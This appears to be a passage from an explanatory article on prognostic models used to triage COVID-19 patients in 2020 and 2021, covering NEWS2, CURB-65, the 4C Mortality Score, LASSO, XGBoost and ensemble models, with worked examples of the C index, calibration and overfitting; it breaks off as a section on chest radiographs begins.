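# AI triage of COVID-19 patients in 2020 and 2021: the prediction models and what they showed

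## What did hospitals need to predict in 2020, and what is a prognostic model?

AI triage of COVID-19 patients in 2020 and 2021 aimed to forecast which infected people would become gravely ill, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit, whom to watch closely and whom to move to intensive care. The forecasts came from prognostic models, which are rules or algorithms that combine several measurements from one patient, such as age, blood oxygen and a few blood tests, to estimate that patient's risk of a future outcome such as death. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), usually called the living review because they kept updating it until 2022. They found hundreds, ranging from points scores that a nurse can add up by hand to machine-learning systems that analyse medical images.

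### The decisions in a crowded hospital

Triage means deciding whom to admit, monitor closely, move to intensive care or send home, and in what order. In spring 2020, emergency departments had to do this for a disease doctors had known for only a few months, while so many patients were arriving that hospitals risked running out of beds, ventilators and staff.

Sending a patient home was risky because mild illness could turn severe within days. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for early triage of patients diagnosed with COVID-19* (2021) cites reports that 6 to 12% of patients with mild disease or no symptoms suddenly got worse. Hospitals also could not admit everyone. New York City's public hospitals admitted 46% of the 13,442 people who tested positive there between 5 March and 9 April 2020, according to *Characteristics and outcomes of COVID-19 patients in New York City's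 public hospital system*. Of those admitted, 28% had died by mid-April.

That death rate was not unusual. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, report that in the first large studies 21 to 33% of admitted patients died and 14 to 17% needed a high-dependency or intensive care unit (together, "critical care"). In the largest of those studies, *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*, Docherty, Harrison and colleagues (2020) followed patients in 208 hospitals who fell ill in the first wave. Their median age was 73. By early May 26% had died, 41% had gone home and 34% were still in hospital, so the final death rate was almost certainly higher than 26%. About 17% had gone to critical care, and 10% had needed invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through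 a tube in the windpipe.

Staff had to decide how often to check on admitted patients, who could deteriorate quickly. Among the patients Gupta and colleagues studied at University College Hospital London, half of those who deteriorated did so within about a day and a half of admission. Deaths came later, at a median of 6.6 days.

The choice between ward and critical care was the hardest, because it depended on how likely a patient was to survive the treatment as well as on how ill the patient was. In March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's national body for clinical guidance, published a flowchart for this choice. Under NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020), staff were to score every adult on the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Patients who scored below 5 and wanted critical care would normally be considered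 suitable for it. For patients who scored 5 or above, doctors were to consider other illnesses, the severity of the current one and the patient's wishes before deciding. Patient groups objected, and on 25 March NICE amended the guideline to make the scale one part of a wider assessment and to tell staff not to use it for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism.

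### What doctors already had

In 2020 doctors already had their own judgement, and most British wards also had the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), set out in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A nurse measures six things: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each earns 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and a patient on supplementary oxygen gets 2 more. A patient who scores 5 or 6 should get an urgent review by a ward doctor or acute team nurse. A patient who scores 7 or more should get an emergency assessment by a critical care team and usually a transfer. Suppose a patient breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has a saturation of 93% (2) while on oxygen (2), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), with normal blood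 pressure and no confusion. The total is 8, so this patient would get the emergency assessment. The College describes the score as an aid to clinical assessment and not a substitute for it, and a worried clinician may escalate care whatever the total.

CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, is simpler still. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood (a sign of strained kidneys), a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Its developers derived it in 2003 from 1,068 pneumonia patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and found that the share who died within 30 days rose from under 1% at a score of 0 to around 40% at a score of 4. They suggested that patients scoring 0 or 1 might be treated at home.

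Both scores had gaps for COVID-19. NEWS2 does not include age, yet Docherty and colleagues found that patients of 80 and over died at about eleven times the rate of those under 50, even after adjustment for other major illnesses. It adds 2 points for any supplemental oxygen, whether the patient is on a very low flow or the highest a mask can deliver. It also predicts events in the next 24 hours, which is of limited use to a doctor deciding whether someone can safely go home for a fortnight. CURB-65 predicts outcomes over 30 days, but only 9% of the patients used to develop it died, roughly a third of the proportion among British COVID-19 inpatients, so there was little reason to expect the risk assigned to each score to hold for COVID-19.

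A COVID-19 model was meant to fill these gaps. Its developers could combine age, chronic illnesses and blood tests with the vital signs, fit the weights to data from COVID-19 patients, and produce a probability instead of a points total. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for early triage* also argues that the triage protocols then in force in many countries rested on known risk factors and expert opinion, and that nobody had tested them against patient data. It adds that the protocols sorted people by how ill they were at diagnosis, when they should have considered how ill people would become.

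The hope was reasonable, but to be useful a model had to rank patients better than age and oxygen saturation alone, which a doctor can see at a glance. A model that did no better would add work without adding information.

### What goes into a prognostic model

Three choices define a prognostic model: the predictors (the measurements it uses), the outcome, and the horizon (how far ahead it predicts). The outcome caused the most difficulty. Death is easy to record, but "deterioration" usually combines death with admission to intensive care or the need for help with breathing, and the mix differs from study to study.

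In Britain, Docherty and colleagues recorded 3,954 deaths among patients who never left an ordinary ward and 958 among those who went to critical care. Patients on mechanical ventilators had a median age of 61, twelve years below the median for all admissions. Admission to intensive care therefore reflected a judgement about who would benefit as well as how sick people were. A model trained to predict only intensive care admission could learn to rate a frail 88-year-old as low risk, because such patients were seldom admitted. Training the model to predict either admission or death removes most of this problem. Gupta and colleagues defined deterioration as death or breathing support beyond standard oxygen, wherever it was given, because crowded hospitals were providing such support outside intensive care.

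### Prognostic and diagnostic models

A diagnostic model, by contrast, estimates whether a patient has COVID-19 now. Hospitals urgently needed this in the first months, when many had to send swabs away for polymerase chain reaction (PCR) tests, which confirm infection by detecting the virus's genetic material. Goodman-Meza, Rudas and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning algorithm to increase COVID-19 inpatient diagnostic capacity*, report that results took up to 48 to 96 hours. While they waited, staff treated the patient as infectious and used up scarce protective equipment. Putting an infected patient in a bay with uninfected ones was worse. According to *A systematic review of prediction models to diagnose COVID-19 in adults admitted to healthcare centers*, 12.5% of COVID-19 cases in British and Italian hospitals during the first wave were caught in the hospital itself.

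Routine blood tests and chest scans came back faster than the swab, so researchers tried to predict the swab result from them. In the first version of their living review, which searched for studies up to 24 March 2020, Wynants and colleagues found 18 diagnostic models and only 10 prognostic ones.

The need for diagnostic models then fell, because testing became widely available after the summer of 2020. A diagnostic model of this kind stands in for a laboratory test and loses most of its purpose once the test is quick and plentiful. Wynants and colleagues eventually dropped diagnostic models from their review for that reason. Hospitals still needed prognosis, because no laboratory test can show days in advance whether a patient will need a ventilator.

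### Ranking patients: the C index

Nearly every paper on these models reports a C index, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An invented example with ten patients, three of whom died, shows how to count it. The last column will matter shortly.

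| Patient | Predicted risk of death | What happened | Same risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | died | 30% |
| B | 50% | survived | 25% |
| C | 45% | died | 22.5% |
| D | 35% | survived | 17.5% |
| E | 30% | survived | 15% |
| F | 25% | died | 12.5% |
| G | 20% | survived | 10% |
| H | 15% | survived | 7.5% |
| I | 10% | survived | 5% |
| J | 10% | survived | 5% |

The C index is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gave the patient who died the higher risk. Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs. Patient A, who died, had a higher predicted risk than all seven survivors, which makes 7 correct pairs. Patient C, who also died, had a higher risk than every survivor except B, which makes 6. Patient F, the third death, had a higher risk than G, H, I and J but a lower one than B, D and E, which makes 4. The total is 17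 correct pairs out of 21, so the C index is 0.81. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

With so few patients, the score depends heavily on each outcome. If J had died and F had lived, the same predictions would have scored 13.5 out of 21, or 0.64.

### Getting the risk itself right: calibration

The C index depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Calibration measures whether the risks are the right size. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The predicted risks in the example above add up to 3 deaths, and 3 people died, so the model is right on average.

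The last column shows every risk halved. The order of the patients has not changed, so the C index is still 0.81. But the halved risks add up to only 1.5 expected deaths, and 3 patients died. If the hospital monitors anyone with a risk of 20% or more, staff would watch seven patients under the original risks, including all three who died. Under the halved risks they would watch only A, B and C, and would miss patient F, who died and whose halved risk was 12.5%.

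How much calibration matters depends on the decision. If a ward has three monitored beds and ten candidates, only the order of risk matters, and both versions of the model rank the same three people highest. Calibration becomes important when a hospital acts on a fixed threshold, as it must when deciding whom to send home, or when a doctor tells a family what the chances are. A model that gives all ten patients a risk of 30% is right on average, but its C index is 0.5 and it can't help doctors choose between them.

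Researchers check calibration by plotting predicted against observed risk and by reporting two numbers. Calibration-in-the-large should be 0. A positive value means that the predicted risks are too low overall, as in the halved column, and a negative value means that they are too high. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope under 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with low risks predicted too low and high risks too high.

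Calibration also tends to fail before ranking does when circumstances change. If a new treatment cuts everybody's risk of dying by a third, the ranking of patients stays the same, but every predicted risk is now too high. Wynants and colleagues expected new variants and vaccination to have a similar effect, changing the absolute risks more than the order.

### Overfitting and the kinds of validation

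A model can also look accurate because it has fitted chance patterns in one small dataset. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model less accurate on new patients.

Suppose a research team records thirty measurements for each of the ten patients above, none with any bearing on survival. When the patients are ranked by one of these measurements, the three who died can occupy 120 equally likely sets of places. In two of these, the dead have either the three highest values or the three lowest, so each measurement has a 1 in 60 chance of separating the dead from the living perfectly. If the thirty measurements are independent of one another, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. A team that built a model on that measurement would report a C index of 1, but could expect about 0.5 in the next ten patients.

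Real datasets were larger and real predictors were not pure noise, so the effect was usually milder. It is worse when fewer patients have the outcome, when there are more candidate predictors and when the algorithm is more flexible. The CURB-65 study was designed to include at least ten deaths per predictor to guard against it.

How far to trust a reported C index therefore depends on which patients researchers used to test the model. The weakest evidence is apparent performance, which researchers measure by testing the model on the same patients they used to build it. In the example, this test gives a C index of 1.

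Internal validation uses patients from the same source but tries to keep building and testing separate. Researchers may set aside a random part of the data for testing, or use cross-validation, in which they test on each part in turn after rebuilding the model on the others. In bootstrapping, they draw many new samples from the original patients, rebuild the model on each, and measure how much worse it does on the full original group than on its own sample. This gives an estimate of the optimism to subtract from the original model's score. These methods work only if the researchers repeat every modelling step each time they rebuild the model. A team that picked its lucky measurement using all ten patients and cross-validated afterwards would still see a perfect score, because the choice had already used the test patients' outcomes. Even a faultless internal validation does not test how the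 model would perform at a hospital with older patients, a different laboratory or a different admission policy.

External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a different source, so overfitting to the original data no longer inflates its measured performance. The test still needs enough events, such as deaths, to be informative. Gupta and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 100, which requires nearly 400 patients at a death rate of 26%. The result is evidence only for the place and period tested, so Wynants and colleagues asked for validation across several settings, preferably by researchers who had not helped build the model.

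A model can be accurate without helping patients. Researchers can estimate whether acting on its alarms would do more good than harm, using a measure called net benefit, but the calculation assumes that staff respond to the alarms and that responding helps. Doctors may have already spotted the same patients, have no better treatment to offer them, or come to ignore the alarms because there are too many. A falsely low risk estimate may also reassure doctors when they should be worried. Finding out whether a model helps requires a trial that randomly assigns some patients, wards or hospitals to care with the model and others to care without it, then compares how many people die or need a ventilator.

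## What was built from admission data, and how did it turn measurements into a risk?

The first version of the living review, which Wynants and colleagues published in April 2020, listed 31 models. The third update, with a search up to 1 July 2020, listed 232, and the final one, with a search up to 17 February 2021, listed 731. The last figure also counts each external validation, which is a test of an existing model on new patients. It includes 125 diagnostic models carried over from earlier updates, 381 new prognostic models and 225 external validations of prognostic models. Of the 606 prognostic entries, 593 are for people who already had a COVID-19 diagnosis, and the rest estimate risk in the general population.

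Most teams had few patients. The median new model was built on data from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. By the CURB-65 standard of ten events per predictor, 74 events would support about seven predictors. Of the 606 new models, 92% used data from a single country.

The reported accuracy was nevertheless good, though probably overstated, since Wynants and colleagues rated 90% of the 606 models at high risk of bias. Among models for patients with a diagnosis, the median C index was 0.81, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.75 and 0.89. The median was 0.83 for models of death and of progression to severe disease. It was lower, at 0.77, for models of intensive care admission, perhaps because admission also depends on doctors' judgement and on free beds.

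Many papers reported little beyond the C index. Only 26% of the models for diagnosed patients came with a calibration plot, and 65% had no stated horizon, so a reader could not tell whether a 20% risk of death meant within a week or within two months. For 69% of the new models, the developers published no equation. Some offered a web calculator or a printed chart instead, but without the equation, other researchers cannot easily run a model on thousands of their own patients or adjust it if its predicted risks turn out too high.

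### From measurements to a probability

Many prognostic models, including two of those described below, use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the pandemic. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A model with two predictors might look like this:

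log-odds of death = −6 + 0.06 × age + 1 if oxygen saturation is below 92%

The weights here are invented. For a 70-year-old with low saturation, the total is −6 + 4.2 (for age) + 1 (for low saturation) = −0.8. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of 0.45, which is a risk of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%. The same patient with normal saturation has a total of −1.8 and a risk of 14%. Software finds the weights by searching for the values that make the outcomes recorded in the dataset as probable as possible.

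In this model, low saturation multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, about 2.7. This adds 17 percentage points to the 70-year-old's risk and raises a 30-year-old's risk from 1.5% to 3.9%. If low saturation actually multiplied the odds by more in older people, the model could not represent the difference unless its developers added a term for it. Supporters of machine learning hoped that more flexible methods would find such patterns automatically.

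### A points score: the 4C Mortality Score

A points score is a regression simplified so that someone can calculate it in their head. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, built the best known British example, the 4C Mortality Score, which predicts death in hospital. They used the same national study as Docherty and colleagues. Their dataset was very large by COVID-19 standards, with 35,463 patients from 260 hospitals, recruited up to 20 May 2020, of whom 11,426 died.

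They began with 41 candidate predictors. They dropped 13 that were missing for more than a third of patients and merged seven chronic illnesses into a count, which left 21. Then they fitted smooth curves showing how the risk of death changed with each measurement, and kept the eight predictors that contributed most. Where a kept measurement was missing, they filled the gap with plausible values estimated from the patient's other data, and repeated this ten times so that the result reflected the uncertainty in those estimates.

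A model using the curves would have been more exact, but it would have needed a computer. So the team cut each measurement into bands, fitted a logistic regression to the bands, and scaled the weights into whole points. The table gives the points and applies them to the invented patient from the previous section who scored 8 on NEWS2. This example adds that he is a 72-year-old man with diabetes whose saturation was 89% before staff gave him oxygen.

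| Predictor | Points | The patient | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50: 0; 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 | 72 | 6 |
| Sex | female: 0; male: 1 | male | 1 |
| Number of chronic illnesses | none: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 | one | 1 |
| Breaths per minute | under 20: 0; 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation on room air | 92% or more: 0; under 92%: 2 | 89% | 2 |
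| Glasgow Coma Scale (level of consciousness) | 15, fully alert: 0; under 15: 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Urea in the blood (mmol/L) | under 7: 0; 7–14: 1; over 14: 3 | 8 | 1 |
| C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation (mg/L) | under 50: 0; 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 | 120 | 2 |

His total is 14 out of a possible 21. To turn this into a risk, a doctor looks up the share of earlier patients with the same score who died in hospital. ISARIC 4C, the research consortium that produced the score, publishes these figures, and 44.6% of patients with 14 points died. If he were 45 and everything else were the same, he would score 8, and 14.4% of patients with that score died. His NEWS2 score would be 8 at either age, because NEWS2 doesn't include age.

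The observed death rate rises from 19.2% at 9 points to 77.4% at 19 points. The odds of death therefore increase by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.3 for each point.

Because the score sorts measurements into bands, small differences between patients can change it a lot. Two men might each have one chronic illness, low saturation, slightly raised urea and no confusion. One is 59, breathes 19 times a minute and has a C-reactive protein of 99. The other is 60, breathes 20 times a minute and has a C-reactive protein of 100. No doctor would treat them differently, but the first scores 8, which has a death rate of 14.4%, and the second scores 12, which has a death rate of 32.9%. Cases this extreme must be rare, since most patients are not close to three boundaries at once.

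Knight and colleagues tested the score on 22,361 patients who entered the study after 20 May. The C index was 0.77, compared with 0.79 in the patients used to build the score. Calibration was almost perfect. The average predicted risk was 30.1%, and 30.1% of the patients died. The new patients came from the same study only a few weeks later, so this was a fairly easy test. The C index differed by no more than 0.01 between the north and south of Britain, and was somewhat higher in Black and Asian patients than in white patients.

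The older scores did worse on these patients. Among those with the necessary measurements recorded, the original NEWS had a C index of 0.65 and CURB-65 had 0.72. The comparison puts NEWS at a slight disadvantage because it predicts outcomes within the next 24 hours.

For triage, what matters is how many patients the score can move out of the middle. Knight and colleagues proposed four groups.

| Points | Share of patients | Died in hospital |
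|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 7% | 1.2% |
| 4–8 | 22% | 9.9% |
| 9–14 | 52% | 31.4% |
| 15 or more | 19% | 61.5% |

More than half the patients were in a group whose death rate was almost the same as the overall rate of 30.1%, so a doctor learns very little from the group alone. The exact score is more useful, because the death rate within the group rises from 19% at 9 points to 45% at 14.

Knight and colleagues suggested that patients with 3 points or fewer might be suitable for care outside hospital. But all the patients in the study had been admitted, so this group's 1.2% death rate is for people who had oxygen and nurses at hand, and it could have been higher at home. They warn that the score is not for use in the community.

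### Letting a penalty choose the predictors

Overfitting was a minor concern for Knight and colleagues because their data included so many deaths. Teams with a few hundred patients needed to guard against it, and many used a form of logistic regression called the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator).

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that fit the data best. The LASSO instead minimises the sum of two things:

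misfit to the data + λ × (total size of all the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the result is ordinary logistic regression. As λ rises, a predictor must improve the fit by more to keep a nonzero weight, because the improvement has to exceed the penalty that the weight adds.

The penalty also removes some predictors entirely. It grows by λ for each unit of weight, however small the weight is. If moving a weight slightly away from zero improves the fit by less than the penalty grows, the best weight is exactly zero and the predictor drops out of the model. In the simplest case, with unrelated predictors on a common scale, the LASSO subtracts λ from the size of each weight and stops at zero. With a λ of 0.10, weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.08 become 0.50, 0.15 and 0. The LASSO shrinks the remaining weights by design,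 because weights fitted to a small dataset tend to be too large, which makes predictions too extreme.

Developers usually try many values of λ and choose between them by cross-validation.

Carr, Bendayan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and improvement of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for COVID-19*, used the method to find which routine measurements would improve the score that British wards already used. They studied 1,276 patients admitted to two hospitals in south-east London in March and April 2020, of whom 389 (31%) died or went to intensive care within 14 days. The candidate predictors included the total NEWS2 score, the separate vital signs, age, sex, common blood tests and chronic illnesses.

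Carr and colleagues chose a stronger penalty than the λ with the best cross-validated result, accepting a C index one standard error (a measure of chance variation) lower. This slightly reduces apparent accuracy but shortens the list of predictors, leaving out some that might be flukes. Nine predictors remained, in order of weight: the NEWS2 score, oxygen flow rate, urea, age, oxygen saturation, C-reactive protein, a measure of kidney function, the count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (another type).

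Oxygen flow rate came second, which makes sense because NEWS2 doesn't include it. It is more surprising that the chronic illnesses were all absent, since they add points to the 4C score. Carr and colleagues suggest that their effect may already show in the blood tests and vital signs. When two predictors carry much the same information, the LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, so a predictor's absence does not mean it is unrelated to the outcome.

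The C index was 0.700 with NEWS2 and age alone and 0.735 with all nine predictors, a modest gain. Both figures come from an internal validation that repeated every modelling step. At a risk threshold of 30%, the larger model would have identified about 286 of the 389 patients who became severely ill, compared with about 303 for NEWS2 and age, but it would have raised about 100 fewer false alarms among the 887 others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a severe case than to check a patient needlessly. Carr and colleagues said their priority was to avoid missing severe cases, and by that criterion alone, the simpler model did better at this threshold.

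They also tested the finished model on 6,237 patients at five hospital groups in England, one hospital in Oslo and two in Wuhan. The extra predictors improved the ranking at these sites too, but the predicted risks were too low at most of them. When they predicted only the first three days, the LASSO kept two predictors, NEWS2 and oxygen flow, and the C index rose from 0.764 to 0.789. Vital signs apparently already contain much of the information useful for predicting the next few days.

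### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether oxygen saturation is below 92%, and assigns everyone in a group the same risk. One small tree gives only rough estimates, so boosting combines hundreds of them, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

In this example, again with ten invented patients, three died. The model starts by predicting the average risk, 30%, for everyone. Each patient's error is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the prediction, so it is +0.7 for those who died and −0.3 for those who survived.

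The software now looks for the split that best explains these errors. Suppose it is oxygen saturation below 92%. Four patients have low saturation and two of them died, so their average error is +0.2. One of the other six died, so their average error is −0.13. Boosting adds only part of each correction, here half, to avoid fitting chance patterns. The predicted risk becomes 40% for patients with low saturation and 23% for the rest.

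Next, the software calculates the errors that remain and looks for the split that best explains those. Say it is being 75 or over. Four patients are that old: the two with low saturation, who both died, and two with normal saturation, one of whom died. Adding half the average remaining error in each age group gives these predictions:

| | 75 or over | Under 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Low saturation | 62% | 26% |
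| Normal saturation | 45% | 9% |

A real model runs for many more rounds and makes its corrections to the log-odds, which keeps every risk between 0 and 100%. Its trees usually have several splits in a row, which lets it pick up patterns that plain logistic regression misses. For example, a tree that splits on age first and then on a blood test can give the test a large effect in old patients and none in young ones. Developers also don't have to decide in advance where a measurement becomes dangerous. But with enough rounds, boosting can fit almost any dataset perfectly, including its chance patterns, so developers have to limit the number and depth of the trees.

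XGBoost, short for Extreme Gradient Boosting, is a popular program for building prediction models. In *Machine Learning to Predict Mortality and Critical Events*, Vaid, Somani and colleagues applied it to patients in the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They built the models from 73 features in the electronic records of 1,514 patients admitted to the main hospital between 15 March and 1 May 2020. They trained separate models to predict death and "critical events" over 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. A critical event was death, intensive care, intubation or discharge to a hospice.

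Vaid and colleagues then tested the models on 2,201 patients at the system's four other hospitals over the same weeks. For death, the C index was 0.88 at 3 days, 0.86 at 5 and 7 days, and 0.84 at 10 days, nearly the same as in cross-validation at the main hospital. For critical events it was between 0.78 and 0.81. Few teams in 2020 tested their models on this many patients from other sites. But all five hospitals belonged to one health system and shared protocols and ways of ordering tests, and the team acknowledges that the results may therefore apply less well elsewhere.

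A further test used 383 patients admitted to any of the five hospitals after 1 May. The results for predicting death ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Between 1.1% and 8.0% of these patients died, depending on the time window, so some of the results are based on only a few deaths and are weak evidence of how well the model performed.

Vaid and colleagues calculated how much each feature shifted the average patient's predicted risk. Age, C-reactive protein, lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue) and the anion gap (a sign of acid in the blood) mattered most for predicting death within a week. For critical events, the most important features were acute kidney injury, lactate dehydrogenase, breathing rate and blood glucose.

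Age was not a strong predictor of critical events, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the model relied on more direct signs of illness. Another possible reason is that critical events included intensive care as well as death. If New York doctors, like British ones, tended to send younger patients to intensive care, older patients would have been more likely to die but less likely to be admitted there.

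The importance of acute kidney injury as a predictor also needs some caution, because the team identified it from diagnosis codes entered during the hospital stay, and kidneys often fail as patients deteriorate. Vaid and colleagues state that the predictions used no later information, but a diagnosis code is harder to date than a blood test.

"At admission" was a loose term. Vaid and colleagues used the first blood result within 36 hours, because laboratories were overwhelmed, and Carr and colleagues used the first within 48 hours. Staff surely took most first measurements on arrival, but many patients deteriorated within those two days, so a model that sometimes used second-day results had an advantage over a doctor in the emergency department.

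### Four methods in one model

In *Machine learning based early warning system enables accurate mortality risk prediction*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2020) combined methods to try to make predictions more accurate. They started with 2,520 patients from three hospital sites in Wuhan who had died or gone home by 21 March 2020, and excluded 360. They randomly split the patients from one site, using 621 (86 deaths) to build the model and 622 to test it. They also tested it on 801 patients from the second site and 116 from the third, where nearly half had cancer.

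Gao and colleagues started with 53 recorded features and removed those with too many missing values, which left 34. The LASSO cut these to 14, including age, sex, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, several blood tests and the number of chronic illnesses. The training data had only two or three deaths for each of the 34 candidates, and one result looks like a consequence of this. In the LASSO model, chronic kidney disease lowered a patient's predicted risk of death, but only 13 patients in the training group had the disease. In a Spanish dataset described below, 35 of 50 patients with chronic kidney disease died or needed a ventilator. The LASSO model also included blood urea nitrogen, which is high when kidneys fail, so the negative weight for kidney disease may partly offset that. It could equally be chance.

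The researchers trained six methods on the 14 predictors and kept the four that did best: logistic regression, boosted trees, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin) and a neural network (layers of weighted sums, each calculated from the results of the layer before). The final risk is a weighted average of the four models' risk estimates. The researchers set the weights by hand, at 25% for logistic regression, 10% for boosted trees, 30% for the support vector machine and 35% for the neural network.

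The C index was 0.962 on the held-out patients from the first site, 0.976 at the second site and 0.925 at the third. These are among the highest values reported for a dataset of this size. The paper's claim that the model could predict death up to 20 days ahead rests on the median time from admission to death or discharge, which was 17 to 21 days in the test groups. Most of those patients went home, so the figure mainly describes how long people stayed in hospital and does not show how early the model could identify those who would die.

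The model was also less useful for flagging high-risk patients than its C index suggests. Gao and colleagues labelled patients as high risk if their predicted risk was 60% or more. At the second site, this threshold identified 27 of the 60 patients who died. Its accuracy, the share of patients it labelled correctly, was 95.5%, but labelling everyone low risk would have scored 92.5%, because so few died. A lower threshold would have caught more of the deaths but raised more false alarms. Since the model ranked patients so well, that trade-off would probably have been worthwhile.

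### Did the complex methods beat the simple ones?

Gao's 0.96 and the 4C score's 0.77 come from different patients, so they cannot show which model was better. The median age was about 73 among the British inpatients and about 63 in Wuhan. About 30% of the British patients died, compared with between 7.5% and 16% in Wuhan. Ranking patients by risk is easier when many are plainly well and a few are plainly very ill than when nearly everyone is old and sick. Gao and colleagues also excluded 33 patients who died within a day of admission, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

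Methods can be compared fairly when they are tested on the same patients, as they were in three of these papers. All the values are C indexes for death.

| Study | Test patients | Simpler method | More complex method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 22,361 later patients in the same study | 4C points score: 0.767 | XGBoost: 0.779 |
| Vaid and colleagues | 2,201 at four other hospitals | Logistic regression and LASSO: 0.82–0.83 | XGBoost: 0.84–0.88 |
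| Gao and colleagues | 622 at the first site | Logistic regression: 0.961 | Ensemble: 0.962 |
| Gao and colleagues | 801 at the second site | Logistic regression: 0.972 | Ensemble: 0.976 |
| Gao and colleagues | 116 at the third site | Logistic regression: 0.921 | Ensemble: 0.925 |

The more complex method did better every time, but usually by very little. Gao's ensemble improved the AUC by at most 0.004 over plain logistic regression, and at the second site the support vector machine alone did slightly better than the ensemble. In the British data XGBoost gained 0.012 over the points score, which means it ranked about one more pair of patients in every hundred correctly.

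The British comparison is the most convincing because flexible methods need a lot of data. A team with 86 deaths could reasonably say that its boosted trees had too little data, but Knight and colleagues had more than 11,000 deaths. They gave XGBoost 28 predictors, against eight for the score, and it still predicted hardly any better. The most likely explanation is that a few measurements taken on arrival contain most of the available information about who will die, and that the risk rises fairly steadily with each of them.

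XGBoost's raw risk percentages were less accurate than those from the 4C points score. Knight and colleagues compared them using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. The 4C score had a Brier score of 0.171 and XGBoost 0.197, while giving every patient the average risk of 30.1% would have scored 0.210. Knight and colleagues had tuned XGBoost to classify and rank patients, and recalibrating it would probably have closed much of the gap.

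The Mount Sinai result is the main exception, with a gain of up to about 0.05. There, the two methods used different data. Logistic regression cannot handle missing values, so Vaid and colleagues dropped the features that were missing for more than 30% of patients and filled the other gaps with estimates from similar patients. At each split, XGBoost sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch reduces the errors most, so it could use every feature without filling the gaps.

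Vaid and colleagues also ran XGBoost on data with the missing values filled in, and it lost most of its lead. At the four other hospitals it then scored between 0.72 and 0.83 for death, no better than logistic regression, so its advantage came mainly from how it handled missing values. That can help in a hospital, where gaps are normal and nobody has time to fill them. But it can also be fragile, because a missing test often reflects a doctor's decision not to order it. Vaid and colleagues note, for example, that patients already on blood thinners are the ones who get clotting tests on admission. A model can learn such habits as if they were facts about the disease, and the habits may be different at the next hospital. The study found no sign that data were missing more often for patients who died.

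Marcos, Belhassen-García and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a severity of disease score and classification model*, also found that a model with few predictors did almost as well as one with many. They used data from 918 patients in Salamanca to train three methods to predict death or mechanical ventilation: XGBoost, a random forest (which averages many trees grown independently) and penalised logistic regression. The best C index was 0.86 with about 140 predictors and 0.85 with seven. With seven, the three methods did not differ significantly. The seven-predictor model scored 0.83 on 352 patients in Barcelona.

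Knight and colleagues preferred the short list because their XGBoost model needed many more measurements and an app or website to do the calculation, which is awkward for staff in protective equipment at the bedside.

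## How did models use chest radiographs, and what did the images add?

The models in the previous section relied mainly on bedside and laboratory measurements. COVID-19 does much of its damage in the lungs, so a chest X-ray (radiograph) might reveal something those measurements missed, and many patients had one within hours of reaching hospital. X-rays are also easier to obtain than computed tomography (CT) scans, which show the lungs in three dimensions. X-rays cost less, expose the patient to less radiation and carry less risk of contaminating the equipment, according to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2020).

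In 2020 most researchers who worked with images used them for diagnosis. *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* (Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 44 studies published up to 24 May 2020, 40 on diagnosis and 4 on prognosis. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) searched up to 3 October 2020 and examined 61 papers in detail. Of the 18 on prognosis, 14 used CT and only four used X-rays. Only seven of the models combined images with clinical data such as vital signs, blood tests and chronic illnesses.

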